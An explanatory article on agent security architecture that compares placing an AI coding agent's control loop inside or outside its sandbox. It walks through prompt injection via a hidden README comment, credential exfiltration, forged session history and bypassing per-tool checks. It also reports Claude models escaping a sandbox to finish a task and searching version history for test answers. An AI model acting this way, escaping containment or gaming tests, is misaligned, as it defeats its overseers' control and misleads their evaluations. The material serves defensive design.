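# Where an AI agent's control loop should run: inside or outside its sandbox

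## What are the agent loop and the sandbox, and why does it matter which side the loop is on?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it open files, run commands and call other services. The model itself only turns text into text, so a loop around it sends the model text, carries out the actions it requests, adds the results to the text and sends everything back until the task ends. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. They run commands on real computers, so their builders usually confine those commands to a sandbox, an environment in which something the commands cannot control limits their access to files, the network and other programs.

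The loop is a program too, and it can run either inside the sandbox with the commands it starts or outside, where those commands cannot alter it. Builders do both, and the choice affects how well an operator can contain, watch and stop an agent.

### The loop

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, call the loop the most basic infrastructure an agent has. Its essentials fit in ten lines:

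```
 1  history = [rules, tool_descriptions, user_request]
 2  while True:
 3      reply = call_model(history, MODEL_KEY)
 4      log.write(reply)
 5      if reply has no tool call: return reply.text
 6      if allowed(reply.tool_call):
 7          result = run(reply.tool_call)
 8      else: result = "refused"
 9      log.write(result)
10      history = history + [reply, result]
```

Line 3 usually sends a request over the network to the company that hosts the model, so the loop needs a route to that company and a key for its service. Lines 4 and 9 need somewhere to keep a log. Line 6 needs a policy, which may be a list of permitted commands or a person who clicks "allow". Line 7 needs the tools and any credentials they use, such as a token for uploading code to a private repository.

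Lines 1 and 10 are the agent's memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that every request Codex sends to the model is self-contained. On each pass, the loop resends the whole conversation, including earlier tool calls and their results, or a shortened version if the conversation has grown too long for the model. Anyone who can edit that history can therefore give the model a false account of what happened. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested this on three command-line coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When resuming a saved session that contained a forged record, all three loaded the record as a message from the user. Forging the record requires write access to the user's files, and whether the agent's own commands have that access depends on where the loop saves its sessions.

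The tools in line 7 need not all run in the same place. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol) run outside that sandbox and must enforce their own limits.

The loop, together with its tool routing, approvals, logging and saved state, is usually called the harness. Some writers, including Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Code as Agent Harness* and Gertler and colleagues, also count the sandbox as part of the harness. The question of placement requires treating the two separately, so here the harness is the software that drives the model, and the sandbox is the place where commands run.

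### The sandbox

Sandboxes differ mainly in what enforces their limits. An operating-system sandbox runs the command as an ordinary process under rules enforced by the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request for a file or a network connection. Seatbelt is a sandbox of this kind on macOS, and bubblewrap is a common choice on Linux. *Sandlock* (2026) describes another Linux tool, which is designed to have the kernel enforce the separation of rights so that it does not depend on the model's judgment.

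A container gives a group of processes their own view of files and network, but they still use the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that because this kernel enforces the limits, one flaw in it exposes every container on the machine. A system called gVisor reduces the exposure by handling the container's requests in a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, though this makes the container somewhat slower.

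A virtual machine runs its own kernel. The hypervisor, which presents simulated hardware to the virtual machine, isolates it from the host with the help of the processor's virtualization support. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to break out of the hypervisor to reach the host. Micro-VMs such as Firecracker simulate only minimal hardware, so they start fast enough to give every job its own machine.

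These can be partly ranked from weak to strong. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a micro-VM sandbox for macOS, treats containers as weaker than micro-VMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, since that depends on the attacker. The ranking may also matter less than it seems. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable in the company's products, and the part that failed was a network proxy Anthropic had written itself.

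### Where harm comes from

Anthropic groups the risks by source. A user may direct the agent to do damage, either maliciously or because they do not understand the command they ask for. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. An outside attacker may reach the agent through the files, tools and web pages it uses, or through ordinary attacks on its surrounding software.

Model misbehaviour, the second of these, need not involve ill will. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company writes that better models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid.

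In practice the sources can overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. An attacker wrote the instruction, but a legitimate user gave it to the model, so a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that the only defences that work in such a case are limits on the environment, which block network destinations and prevent the agent from opening certain files.

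More often the attacker's words arrive in something the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text. Nakibly and Babo (2026) observe in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the model has no reliable way to tell them apart. When an agent opens a bug report to label it, the report enters the same input as the operator's rules, and the model may follow a sentence in the report as if the operator had written it. A chatbot would then give a bad answer, but an agent can run a command because it has tools.

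Training has made models much harder to fool. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Those rates are good for a model but too high to rely on as a security barrier, so an operator has to plan for line 3 returning a request that serves an attacker.

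### A failing test and a poisoned README

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a repository. The system as a whole holds three credentials: the model key for line 3, a repository token for fetching the code and uploading the fix, and a database password, because the tests query a database. The repository's README, the file that introduces the project, contains a comment that isn't visible on the web page. The comment contains instructions for any AI agent to collect the credentials it can find and send them to an outside address.

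The agent opens the README to learn how to run the tests. Line 10 adds the file, including the comment, to the history, and on the next pass line 3 sends it to the model along with the developer's request. If the model follows the comment, it returns a tool call in the same form as any other. The outcome then depends on lines 6 and 7 and on where the three credentials are.

Few repositories have such READMEs. Nakibly and Babo searched the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI agents and found attacks in the READMEs of four, two of which were renamed copies of the other two. A project's maintainers write its README, so an attack there generally requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. Some 143 million issues and pull requests, which outsiders can write, contained 43 attacks. Of these, 19 tried to steal secrets from the agent, as in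 the example, making this the most common aim. When replayed offline against five models, the attacks worked 19% of the time on one small, fast model.

The census covers only text that GitHub hides from human readers, so it would not include an instruction in plain view among the installation steps, where a reader expects commands. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) built a benchmark for this case by planting instructions by hand in the setup or requirements sections of 500 real READMEs.

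### Permission failures and sandbox failures

Once the model has requested a harmful action, either the permissions or the sandbox can fail. Suppose the database password is available inside the sandbox because the tests need it, and line 6 lets through a command that deletes the tables. The sandbox still worked, since the command touched only what the operator had put within reach. Gertler and colleagues call this "a permission failure inside an intact sandbox". The sandbox itself fails if, for example, a flaw in the kernel lets a command out of its container and into the developer's home directory. After that, no approval rule can contain the command.

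The remedies also differ, because a stronger virtual machine would not protect the deleted tables and a stricter approval policy would not protect the kernel. Anthropic describes a real permission failure in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The product limited network traffic to an allowlist of destinations, which had to include Anthropic's own servers. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The virtual machine was not breached. The fault was in the proxy, which checked where the traffic was going but not whose account would receive it.

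Permission prompts also depend on human attention, which runs out. Claude Code at first required users to approve each write, command and network request, and they approved about 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's records. Anthropic has since put most of its effort into containment, which limits what the agent can do instead of judging each action.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has an old standard for checks of this kind. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to write and run their own programs on it. Controlling who could log in would not help, because the likely attacker was already a legitimate user. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of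 what that program may do. The study set three requirements for this mechanism.

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and the other two requirements then apply to that program as well.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness one can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works.

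Anderson applied these to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, which looked like a reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. That made the operating system part of the security apparatus, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

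Li and colleagues apply the same criteria to coding agents. Rules written into the prompt ("never read credential files") meet none of them, because the model reads the rules and the poisoned README in the same stream and may follow either. The check has to be in code outside the model, as line 6 is, and the system must also invoke it every time. In the agents that Li and colleagues tested, the checks belonged to individual tools, and a file write that the file tool refused succeeded when the agent used the shell.

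The requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof raises the question of where it should run. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor for tool calls and claims it is tamper-proof because it runs in a separate process from the model and the agent cannot modify its rules. The second reason matters more, since almost any harness runs in a separate process from the model, which is often in a distant data centre. The danger comes from the commands that line 7 starts. If they run on the same machine as the monitor and with the same rights, they may be able to rewrite its rules or end its process. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor on the host, outside the agent's environment, where every event in either direction has to pass through it.

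With the loop inside the sandbox, line 6 shares an environment with the commands it is supposed to check. Unless something else separates the two, line 6 can catch an agent's honest mistakes but cannot reliably stop a hijacked agent, and the sandbox boundary is the only reference monitor left. This design can still be sound if the operator treats the loop as untrusted and accepts the possible loss of everything in the sandbox.

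Moving the loop outside the sandbox puts line 6, the model key and the log beyond the commands' reach. But the sandbox then no longer restricts the loop, so under Anderson's rule about exempt programs, the loop becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. A ten-line loop would easily meet that standard. A working harness is much larger, and it receives every result that comes back from the sandbox, including the README.

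## Where do current systems run the loop?

Current products place the loop in at least five ways, and following one command through each shows how they differ. Suppose the agent from the earlier example has edited the code and needs to know whether the fix works. The model, on its provider's servers, returns a tool call for the project's test command. For each arrangement, the questions are which program receives that call, which machine runs the tests, and where the model key, the repository token and the database password are kept.

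### One container for the loop and its commands

In the simplest arrangement, the loop runs in the same container as its commands. *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026), written for LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes how developers set this up. They build a container image with the agent already installed, start it as a sandbox and send the agent messages over the network.

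The loop and the tests run in the same container. The loop calls the model with an API key stored there, receives a tool call, and starts the test runner as a separate process. The test runner reads the code from the same disk where the loop writes its log.

An agent that runs its loop inside the sandbox is easy to build. Luzzardi argues against this design in *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox*, but grants that its parts all start and stop together and that existing harnesses run in it unchanged. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes it as a common choice.

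All three credentials from the example normally end up in the container, but an operator can remove some of them early. Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding agent, removes configured secrets after setup, before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. That would protect a token used only to fetch the code. It would not protect the database password, which the tests need while the agent is working, or the model key, which a loop in the container needs on every pass.

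Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, whom Chase quotes, also points out that no part of the agent can have more privileges than its shell tool. If the loop can fetch any web page, so can every command the model writes.

### A remote sandbox that the loop calls as a tool

The loop can instead run on a server and send each command to a sandbox elsewhere. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, supports this design. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* separates the harness, which runs the loop, from "compute", the sandbox with its files, commands, installed packages and network ports. The harness also handles approvals and keeps the saved state of the run.

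Here the loop on the developer's server receives the tool call and checks whether the call needs approval. The sandbox client then passes the command to the sandbox, which may belong to a hosting company such as E2B or Modal. The sandbox runs the tests on its copy of the repository and returns the output, which the loop adds to the history on the server.

The model key stays on the server. The repository token can stay there too if the harness uploads the fix itself. The database password is harder to keep out of the sandbox because the tests run there. OpenAI lets developers pass credentials like this to the sandbox when it starts. It advises them to keep credentials out of prompts and task files, and to give the sandbox only credentials with narrow permissions.

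How well the loop is separated from the commands depends on which sandbox client the developer picks. For first experiments, OpenAI suggests a client that runs the commands on the developer's own machine. Another runs them in a local Docker container, and others use hosted sandboxes. The agent's definition is the same with all of them, so knowing that a product uses this SDK isn't enough to tell how well it separates the two.

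With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the loop as a service. By default it also hosts the sandbox, and its *Cloud environment setup* specifies a fresh Linux container for each session. To run a test, Anthropic's harness sends a command to that container and gets the output back. The session log is append-only and is stored outside both the harness and the container. Tokens for outside services are kept in a separate vault, and a proxy fetches them when a request needs one. Anthropic presents this as a remedy for the single-container design, in which generated code runs next to the credentials and a container failure ends the run.

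A harness on a server can also answer some tool calls without the sandbox. Luzzardi's company, Mendral, builds an agent that many engineers in one organisation share. The model has one tool for reading files. Luzzardi explains that the harness uses the file path to decide where to send each request: project files come from the sandbox, and the agent's shared notes come from a database.

### Sandboxed commands on the user's own computer

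Claude Code and Codex CLI usually run in a terminal on a developer's laptop. The loop is an ordinary program with the developer's permissions, and only the commands it starts run inside the sandbox.

When the tool call arrives, the loop starts the test runner under the limits of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, test runners, package managers and other tools that Codex starts inherit these limits. In the usual mode for local work, the tests can read files but can change only those in the project. If they need something beyond the limits, such as a network connection to the database, Codex asks the developer to approve it. The developer can also choose a mode with no sandbox or approval prompts.

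The agent does much of its work outside this sandbox. In Claude Code, the built-in tools that read files, edit them and fetch web pages follow permission rules in the harness. Anthropic warns that a sandbox rule against reading a file does not stop the built-in reading tool, and that the sandbox's list of permitted domains does not limit the web-fetching tool. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access, as do hooks, the commands a user sets to run at certain points. In the example, the sandbox contains the test runner but not the tool that opens the poisoned README.

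The credentials are on the laptop with the developer's other files, and the sandbox's rules determine which files the tests can read. According to workmux, a tool that competes with this design by isolating whole agents, Claude Code's sandbox leaves the developer's SSH keys readable by default. Codex users can write rules that deny access to particular files, and OpenAI recommends such rules for local secrets.

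### The whole agent in a virtual machine

A developer can confine the entire agent so that the file tools, hooks and MCP servers are behind the same boundary as the commands. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in the company's sandbox runtime, which applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to a complete program. A developer can also use a virtual machine. The University of Cambridge's guide for its technical staff describes Docker Sandboxes, which starts a lightweight virtual machine for the agent.

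In the fullest version of this arrangement, the network policy and the credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The developer shares the project folder with the machine and starts the agent inside it. The loop sends its request to the model without a key, and a credential-injecting proxy outside the machine adds one. When the model returns a tool call, the loop starts the test runner in the same machine, much as it would in a shared container. If the tests try to reach the database, the network policy allows or blocks the connection.

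A hostile test could therefore interfere with the loop, but it could not rewrite the network policy or read a key that only the proxy holds. The virtual machine alone does not protect the key. If the developer copies the model key into the machine, a hostile test could read it there, just as it could in a shared container, even though the machine is better isolated from the host. In February 2026, Chase reported that the sandbox companies E2B and Runloop were still working on vaults that would keep such keys outside the sandbox.

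### The loop at the provider and the sandbox at the customer

Anthropic also lets customers of Managed Agents supply the sandbox themselves. It launched these self-hosted sandboxes on May 19, 2026, according to claudekit, a site that summarises Claude updates. The customer runs a worker, a program that collects jobs from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* sets out the sequence, which for the test command goes as follows:

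1. The developer creates a session, and Anthropic places it in a queue.
2. The worker contacts Anthropic over an outgoing connection, claims the session and downloads any skills (reusable instructions) and stored memory the agent uses.
3. The loop, on Anthropic's servers, calls the model and receives the tool call for the tests.
4. The worker runs the tests on the customer's machine and posts the output back.
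5. The loop adds the output to the history and calls the model again.

The customer's code runs on the customer's machines, but some of that code still leaves them. Anthropic promises in its launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, that files and repositories do not leave, though it specifies in the technical documentation that tool inputs and outputs still go to its servers. If a failing test prints ten lines of source code, Anthropic receives those lines, and if the agent reads a whole file, Anthropic receives all of it.

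The worker doesn't need a model key, because the loop that calls the model runs elsewhere. Anthropic tells customers to keep their Claude API key off the worker's machine, where tool calls could read it. The worker does need an environment key, which lets its holder collect jobs from the queue and submit results. Anyone who stole it could presumably send the loop false test results. In its instructions for this setup, the sandbox company Daytona tells customers to keep the environment key only on the machine that manages the sandboxes.

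According to Anthropic's *Security model*, Anthropic protects the session and the queue, while the customer has to secure the sandbox image, restrict the sandbox's network access and isolate tools from each other.

Anthropic also offers self-hosted environments for Claude Code. Despite the similar name, these run the loop on the customer's machines. *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes programs there that start a Claude Code process for each session, while Anthropic runs the model and stores the transcript.

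The table shows where each part normally sits.

| Arrangement | Loop | Commands | Credentials | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared container | In the container | In the same container | In the container | In the container, unless the operator copies it out |
| Remote sandbox | On a server of the developer or provider | In a separate sandbox | Model key with the loop; others in a vault or, if commands need them, in the sandbox | With the loop or in a separate store |
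| Sandboxed commands (Claude Code, Codex CLI) | On the user's computer, outside the command sandbox | On the same computer, under operating-system limits | On the user's computer; commands can read those the rules do not protect | On the user's disk |
| Whole agent in a virtual machine | In the virtual machine | In the same virtual machine | Outside, with a proxy | In the virtual machine; a proxy outside can also record model calls |
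| Self-hosted sandbox | On the provider's servers | On the customer's machines | Model access at the provider; environment key and service credentials at the customer | At the provider, with session content also passing through the customer's worker |

### When there are several boundaries

Chase divides designs into those with the agent in the sandbox and those with the sandbox as a tool. This division works when there is one sandbox, and he explicitly leaves out sandboxes around single processes, such as those bubblewrap creates. If those are included, the same program can accurately be classified either way, depending on which boundary the writer means. Luzzardi treats Claude Code on a laptop as a loop inside the sandbox, because it shares a machine and a filesystem with the code it works on. Anthropic's documentation puts that loop outside the sandbox, because the operating system's limits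 apply to the commands Claude Code runs, not to Claude Code itself.

If a developer runs Claude Code in a container and leaves its command sandbox on, the loop runs inside the container but outside the command sandbox. A hostile test would have to escape the command sandbox to reach the loop, and then the container to reach the laptop. With the command sandbox off, the test could interfere with the loop directly, though the container would still protect the laptop.

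Some people turn the inner sandbox off. Meridian Labs (2026), which publishes versions of coding agents for use in AI evaluations, changed one mode of Codex CLI in April to run with full access and no approval prompts, so the evaluation's container has to confine the agent. This is reasonable if the container holds nothing worth protecting from the agent, but the harness inside no longer has its own boundary.

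A system runs its loop outside the sandbox if an enforced boundary encloses the commands but not the loop. The same test applies separately to each credential, the log and the approval check. For example, if the loop runs in a virtual machine with the commands and a proxy outside the machine holds the model key, the key is outside the sandbox even though the loop is inside.

### Evaluation frameworks

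People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have particular reason to care where the loop runs, since the model they are testing may try to escape. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), runs the loop outside the sandbox by default. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes Inspect as sending commands into the sandbox when the model requests them. UK AISI has helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and two research organisations, METR and Apollo Research, to adopt its sandboxing tools.

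In Inspect, tool code runs in the main evaluation process, outside the sandbox, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*. The shell tool, for example, starts in that process and passes its command through an interface to the sandbox, often a Docker container. Only work that goes through this interface happens in the container. Inspect's automatically generated Docker settings cut off the container's network but not the outer process's, so a web-search tool or a custom tool can still reach the internet. An evaluator who wants an offline test therefore has to check the tools as well as the container.

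Claude Code and Codex CLI have their own loops, which Inspect can run inside the container. In the setup that UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes, the agent sends its model requests to a proxy at a local address in the container, and the proxy relays them to the Inspect process outside, which calls the model. If the model replies with a request to run the tests, Inspect passes the reply back to the loop, which starts the test runner in the container. Access to the model and the evaluation's record stay outside.

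The outer process also limits what the inner loop can obtain through it. By default it withholds web search and other tools that run on the model provider's servers, because these would reach the network regardless of the container's rules. If the evaluator offers tools that run on the host, Inspect executes a call only if it appeared in a model reply that passed through the bridge. The arguments must match those in the reply or be ones that an approval policy set, and each call in a reply can be executed only once. A loop taken over by a hostile command therefore could not simply invent a call to a host tool.

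This check does not work with every agent. With most current GPT models, Codex CLI has the model write a script that calls the tools. The bridge receives a proposal to run the script but none for the individual calls, so it rejects those calls. UK AISI tells evaluators who want to use host tools with such an agent to turn off the matching requirement, which removes the guarantee that every call came from the model.

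### The debate of 2026

Chase's February 2026 article recommended running the agent inside the sandbox when the two are closely tied or when production should resemble a developer's laptop. It recommended running the agent outside, with the sandbox as a tool, when keys should stay out of the sandbox or the agent's code changes often. LangChain's own framework, deepagents, supports both designs. Employees of E2B and Runloop reviewed the article, and both companies sell sandboxes, which customers need either way. Tomas Beran of E2B noted that customers who keep the loop outside can pay for a sandbox only while code is running.

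OpenAI and Anthropic then released products that separate the loop from the commands. In its report on self-hosted sandboxes, VentureBeat wrote that Anthropic's approach splits the agent loop from tool execution and that existing approaches, "including OpenAI's", do not. If this means that OpenAI doesn't separate the loop from the commands, it conflicts with OpenAI's documentation. There, OpenAI calls the boundary between harness and compute "the key split" and warns that a harness inside the sandbox puts orchestration and model-directed work within the same boundary.

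Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes and OpenAI's Agents SDK both separate the loop from the commands, but they differ in who controls the loop. With Anthropic's sandboxes, Anthropic runs the loop and stores the session, while the customer runs the tools. With OpenAI's SDK, developers can run the loop on their own servers and choose which company hosts the sandbox, so they can keep the approvals and the main log in-house.

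By July, according to Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox*, the industry was moving the loop outside the sandbox "for mature projects", amid a debate that had run since the start of the year. Rivet lists recent platforms from OpenAI, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp. Its argument is partly about security, and it assumes that an agent may leak or misuse anything in the sandbox. It also argues that a loop inside the sandbox stops when the sandbox crashes, and that a sleeping sandbox cannot wake itself for a scheduled task.

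The list shows where several companies are putting new platforms, but not where most agents run. New tools for the opposite design were still appearing on June 30, when *Run Any Coding Agent in a Sandbox, With One chat() Call* (Tuzlak, 2026) introduced a TanStack software layer that runs existing coding agents inside a sandbox, because those agents expect a real filesystem and a shell. Rivet concedes that Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode do not natively support controlling a remote sandbox from a loop outside it.

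Several advocates have a commercial interest in where the loop runs. Rivet offers the infrastructure for outside loops that its article recommends, although it also publishes a tool for running coding agents inside sandboxes, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Anthropic sells Managed Agents, and its article from June explains why customers should buy it. Unlike Rivet, Mendral does not sell a general platform for outside loops, but it built its own product on that design. Luzzardi also openly acknowledges the design's drawbacks, including giving up off-the-shelf harnesses.

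UK AISI has no such product to sell, so its choice to run Inspect's loop outside the sandbox is better evidence that the security argument has merit. However, the institute is unusual in that it sometimes asks models to try to escape. A company whose agent fixes tests in a disposable container with no valuable credentials may gain much less from keeping the loop outside.

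## What can a hijacked agent reach when the loop runs inside the sandbox?

Suppose the model follows the hidden comment in the poisoned README. Its next tool call is a command that collects credentials and sends them to an outside address. The loop and its commands share one container with nothing separating them, and the approval check lets the command through.

The container holds the key that the loop uses to call the model. Programs usually inherit the environment variables of the program that starts them, so a command started by the loop can read a key stored in a variable unless the loop removes it first. A key stored in a file is no safer if the command runs under the same user account as the loop. Anyone who gets the key can use the model from any computer at the developer's expense until the developer revokes it, even if the container has been deleted.

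The repository token and the database password are there too. The token lets its holder change every repository it covers, which may be many more than the one with the failing test. The password lets its holder read or delete whatever the test account can.

The command can also read the agent's prompts and code, and Chase warns that running the agent in the sandbox makes it much easier to copy all of them out. He is concerned about companies that want to keep their agents' design secret, but that design also includes the approval rules. An attacker who has those rules can look for harmful requests that they allow. If the container has served earlier tasks, their saved conversations may be there too.

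The command can write as well as read, so it can edit the history, the approval rules and the loop's program. This leaves little practical difference between a hijacked model and a hostile command. A hijacked model can start hostile commands, and a hostile command, perhaps one in a test file that the model ran during ordinary work, can hijack the model by rewriting the history.

An egress allowlist could block the address in the README, but it has to include the model provider because the loop calls the model from inside the container. In the Claude Cowork failure, the user's documents left through a destination allowed for this reason.

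### The same attack with the loop outside

If the loop runs on the developer's server and only the commands run in the sandbox, the model still reads the same README and returns the same command. That command can still read the database password, but it can't read the model key or the approval rules. It can't read the repository token either, if the harness fetches the code and uploads the fix itself.

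| What the attacker wants | Loop inside | Loop outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | Commands can copy it | Out of reach |
| Repository token | Commands can copy it | Out of reach if the harness uploads the fix, though commands can alter the code it uploads |
| Database password | Commands can copy it | Commands can copy it |
| Prompts | Commands can read them | Not in the sandbox, but a hijacked model can repeat them |
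| Saved history and memory | Commands can read and rewrite them | Commands can only add their own output; the model may have a tool for writing memory |
| Loop's program, approval rules and limits | Commands can change them | Out of reach |
| Network | Every destination that the loop or any tool needs | Only the destinations that the commands need |
| The agent's other tools | Commands can use their permissions without approval | The model can request them, and the loop can refuse |

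Moving the loop did not protect the database password. The developer can limit the damage by changing what the password gives access to, for example by running the tests against a temporary database of invented records.

Luzzardi goes further, arguing that when the loop and the credentials are outside the sandbox, it contains nothing for the agent to escape to, so there is no permission model to enforce and no credential leak to contain. That is true only if the commands run in the sandbox need no credentials. Even then, the sandbox contains source code that may be worth stealing.

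### Shared permissions

The difference between the two columns follows from a general rule: code in a shared box can use the union of everything that any component in the box may use. In the example, three programs need different things:

- The loop needs the model key and a connection to the model provider.
- Git, the program that fetches and uploads code, needs the repository token and a connection to the code host.
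- The tests need the database password and a connection to the database.

In practice, the loop, git and the tests can each use everything that any of the three needs, which is all six items. Each can also combine items that no single program needed together. For example, a hostile test could read customer records with the database password and upload them with the repository token. An operator who reviewed the three programs one at a time would find each reasonable and could miss this risk.

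An enforced boundary inside the sandbox divides it into smaller sandboxes, and the rule applies to each one, so Claude Code's command sandbox is still useful when the whole program runs in a container.

Nuno Campos's point about the shell tool follows from this rule: no tool in the sandbox can safely have more privilege than the operator is willing to give to any command the model writes.

His example was a tool for fetching web pages. Suppose the developer adds one so that the agent can look up documentation while it fixes the test. The documentation could be on any site, so the tool needs access to the whole web. If the tool runs in the container, the container's network rules have to allow connections to any site, and those rules also apply to the shell. The developer has to remove the allowlist that blocked the address in the README, and the command can now send the credentials there.

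With the loop outside, the fetch tool can run on the server while the sandbox has no web access. Campos describes the security boundary in this setup as "around the bash tool, not the whole agent" (bash is a common shell). The same command then fails because it cannot open a connection. A hijacked model could still use the fetch tool to request a page whose address contains stolen text, but that request has to pass through the loop, which can check and record the address.

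### Credentials in Claude Managed Agents

According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version of the service put the session log, the harness and the sandbox in one container, a design Anthropic later abandoned. Sharing a container saved work, since the harness could edit files directly and the engineers had no interfaces between services to design. But the credentials were in the same container, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment" to reach them.

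An attacker who obtained the tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions and delegated work to them. The original session's limits would not have applied to these sessions, and closing its container would presumably not have stopped them. Anthropic describes this as a possible attack and gives no instance of it.

Anthropic considered it insufficient to issue tokens that permit very little, because this relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with such a token. These assumptions become less safe as models improve. For example, a token may allow writing to only one repository, but if that repository contains the script that deploys the company's software, an agent that thinks of editing the script can affect far more than the repository.

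This is a good reason not to rely on narrow permissions alone, but they still reduce the damage from a mistake or a theft, and Anthropic continues to use them. *Accessing GitHub*, Anthropic's guide to connecting repositories to Managed Agents, tells customers to give each token the minimum permissions it needs. In Claude Cowork, the virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can revoke it without revoking the user's own token.

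The redesign moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens beyond the sandbox's reach in two ways. For git, Anthropic's service uses the customer's token to copy the repository into the sandbox during setup, then adds the token to the local git remote, the saved address git uses to fetch and upload code. Git commands then work without the agent handling the token.

Anthropic uses the vault and its proxy for services that the agent reaches through MCP. The proxy receives a token that identifies the session and uses it to find the matching credential.

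Anthropic says the harness never receives any of these credentials, but Luzzardi writes that in Mendral's design the loop holds the model keys, the users' tokens and the database access. Both designs keep these credentials away from the commands, so they protect equally well against the command in the README.

The difference matters if an attacker takes over the loop, which might happen through a flaw in how it handles what it reads from the sandbox. At Mendral, the attacker would have every credential the loop holds and could use them from anywhere. At Anthropic, the attacker could presumably send requests through the proxy for that session but could not copy the tokens. A harness without credentials also cannot log them by accident. The vault and proxy become the parts that most need protection, but they can be much smaller than a harness and so easier to verify.

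Neither design stops a hijacked model from requesting a harmful call that the loop allows. Pluto Security examined Managed Agents in April 2026 and concluded that the vault prevents an attacker from stealing tokens but not from misusing the tools the agent already has.

Pluto Security ran commands inside the redesigned sandbox and could read environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions to the model. One variable held a signed token for the proxy that controls outgoing traffic. The token revealed the organisation's identifier and the list of permitted destinations, including six that the testers had not configured. The proxy rejected the token when the testers tried it from another container, so an attacker would mainly use it to learn where data can be sent.

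The commands also ran as root, the account with full control of the container, so ordinary file permissions could not have protected the loop if it had still been there. By default, the sandbox could connect to the whole internet. A hijacked agent could not have stolen the tokens in the vault, but unless the customer had restricted the network, it could have sent the source code anywhere.

Anthropic later extended the vault to command-line programs that expect a key in an environment variable. The sandbox contains only a placeholder. Anthropic says the real key replaces the placeholder at the network boundary, and only in requests to domains the customer has allowed.

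According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, this method works for programs that send the key unchanged, but a program that uses the key to compute a signature will produce an invalid one. If a program exchanges the key for a temporary session token, that token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. The method may not work for the database password in the example, since many databases have the client prove that it has the password without sending it. In that case, the real password still has to be in the sandbox.

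### Where Managed Agents keeps the repository token

Anthropic says the redesign wires the token into the local remote, but does not make clear how. Git can store a token in a remote's address, which it keeps in a configuration file inside the repository. If Anthropic does this, any command in the sandbox could read the token, which would defeat the purpose of the redesign.

Anthropic does not specify in its official guide where the token is stored. It explains that the service uses the token to clone the repository and push to it, that the API never returns the token, and that customers can replace it during a session.

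*Managed Agents*, a developer guide in a public software package, is more explicit. It states that the token "is never placed inside the container" and that a git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after a request leaves the sandbox. Its section on tools gives the same explanation. The guide looks like a copy of Anthropic's own material, but its origin is uncertain, so it is weaker evidence than an official page.

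According to the official documentation for Claude Code, a related product, Anthropic keeps GitHub credentials on its servers during cloud sessions that run on its own infrastructure, and a proxy attaches them to requests from the session's virtual machine. Managed Agents most likely works the same way, with the git remote pointing to a proxy. A customer can check this by inspecting the repository's git configuration from inside a session.

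An attacker can copy a token stored in the sandbox and use it elsewhere until someone revokes it. Keeping the token in the proxy prevents this, but a hostile command can still push bad code to the attached repository during the session.

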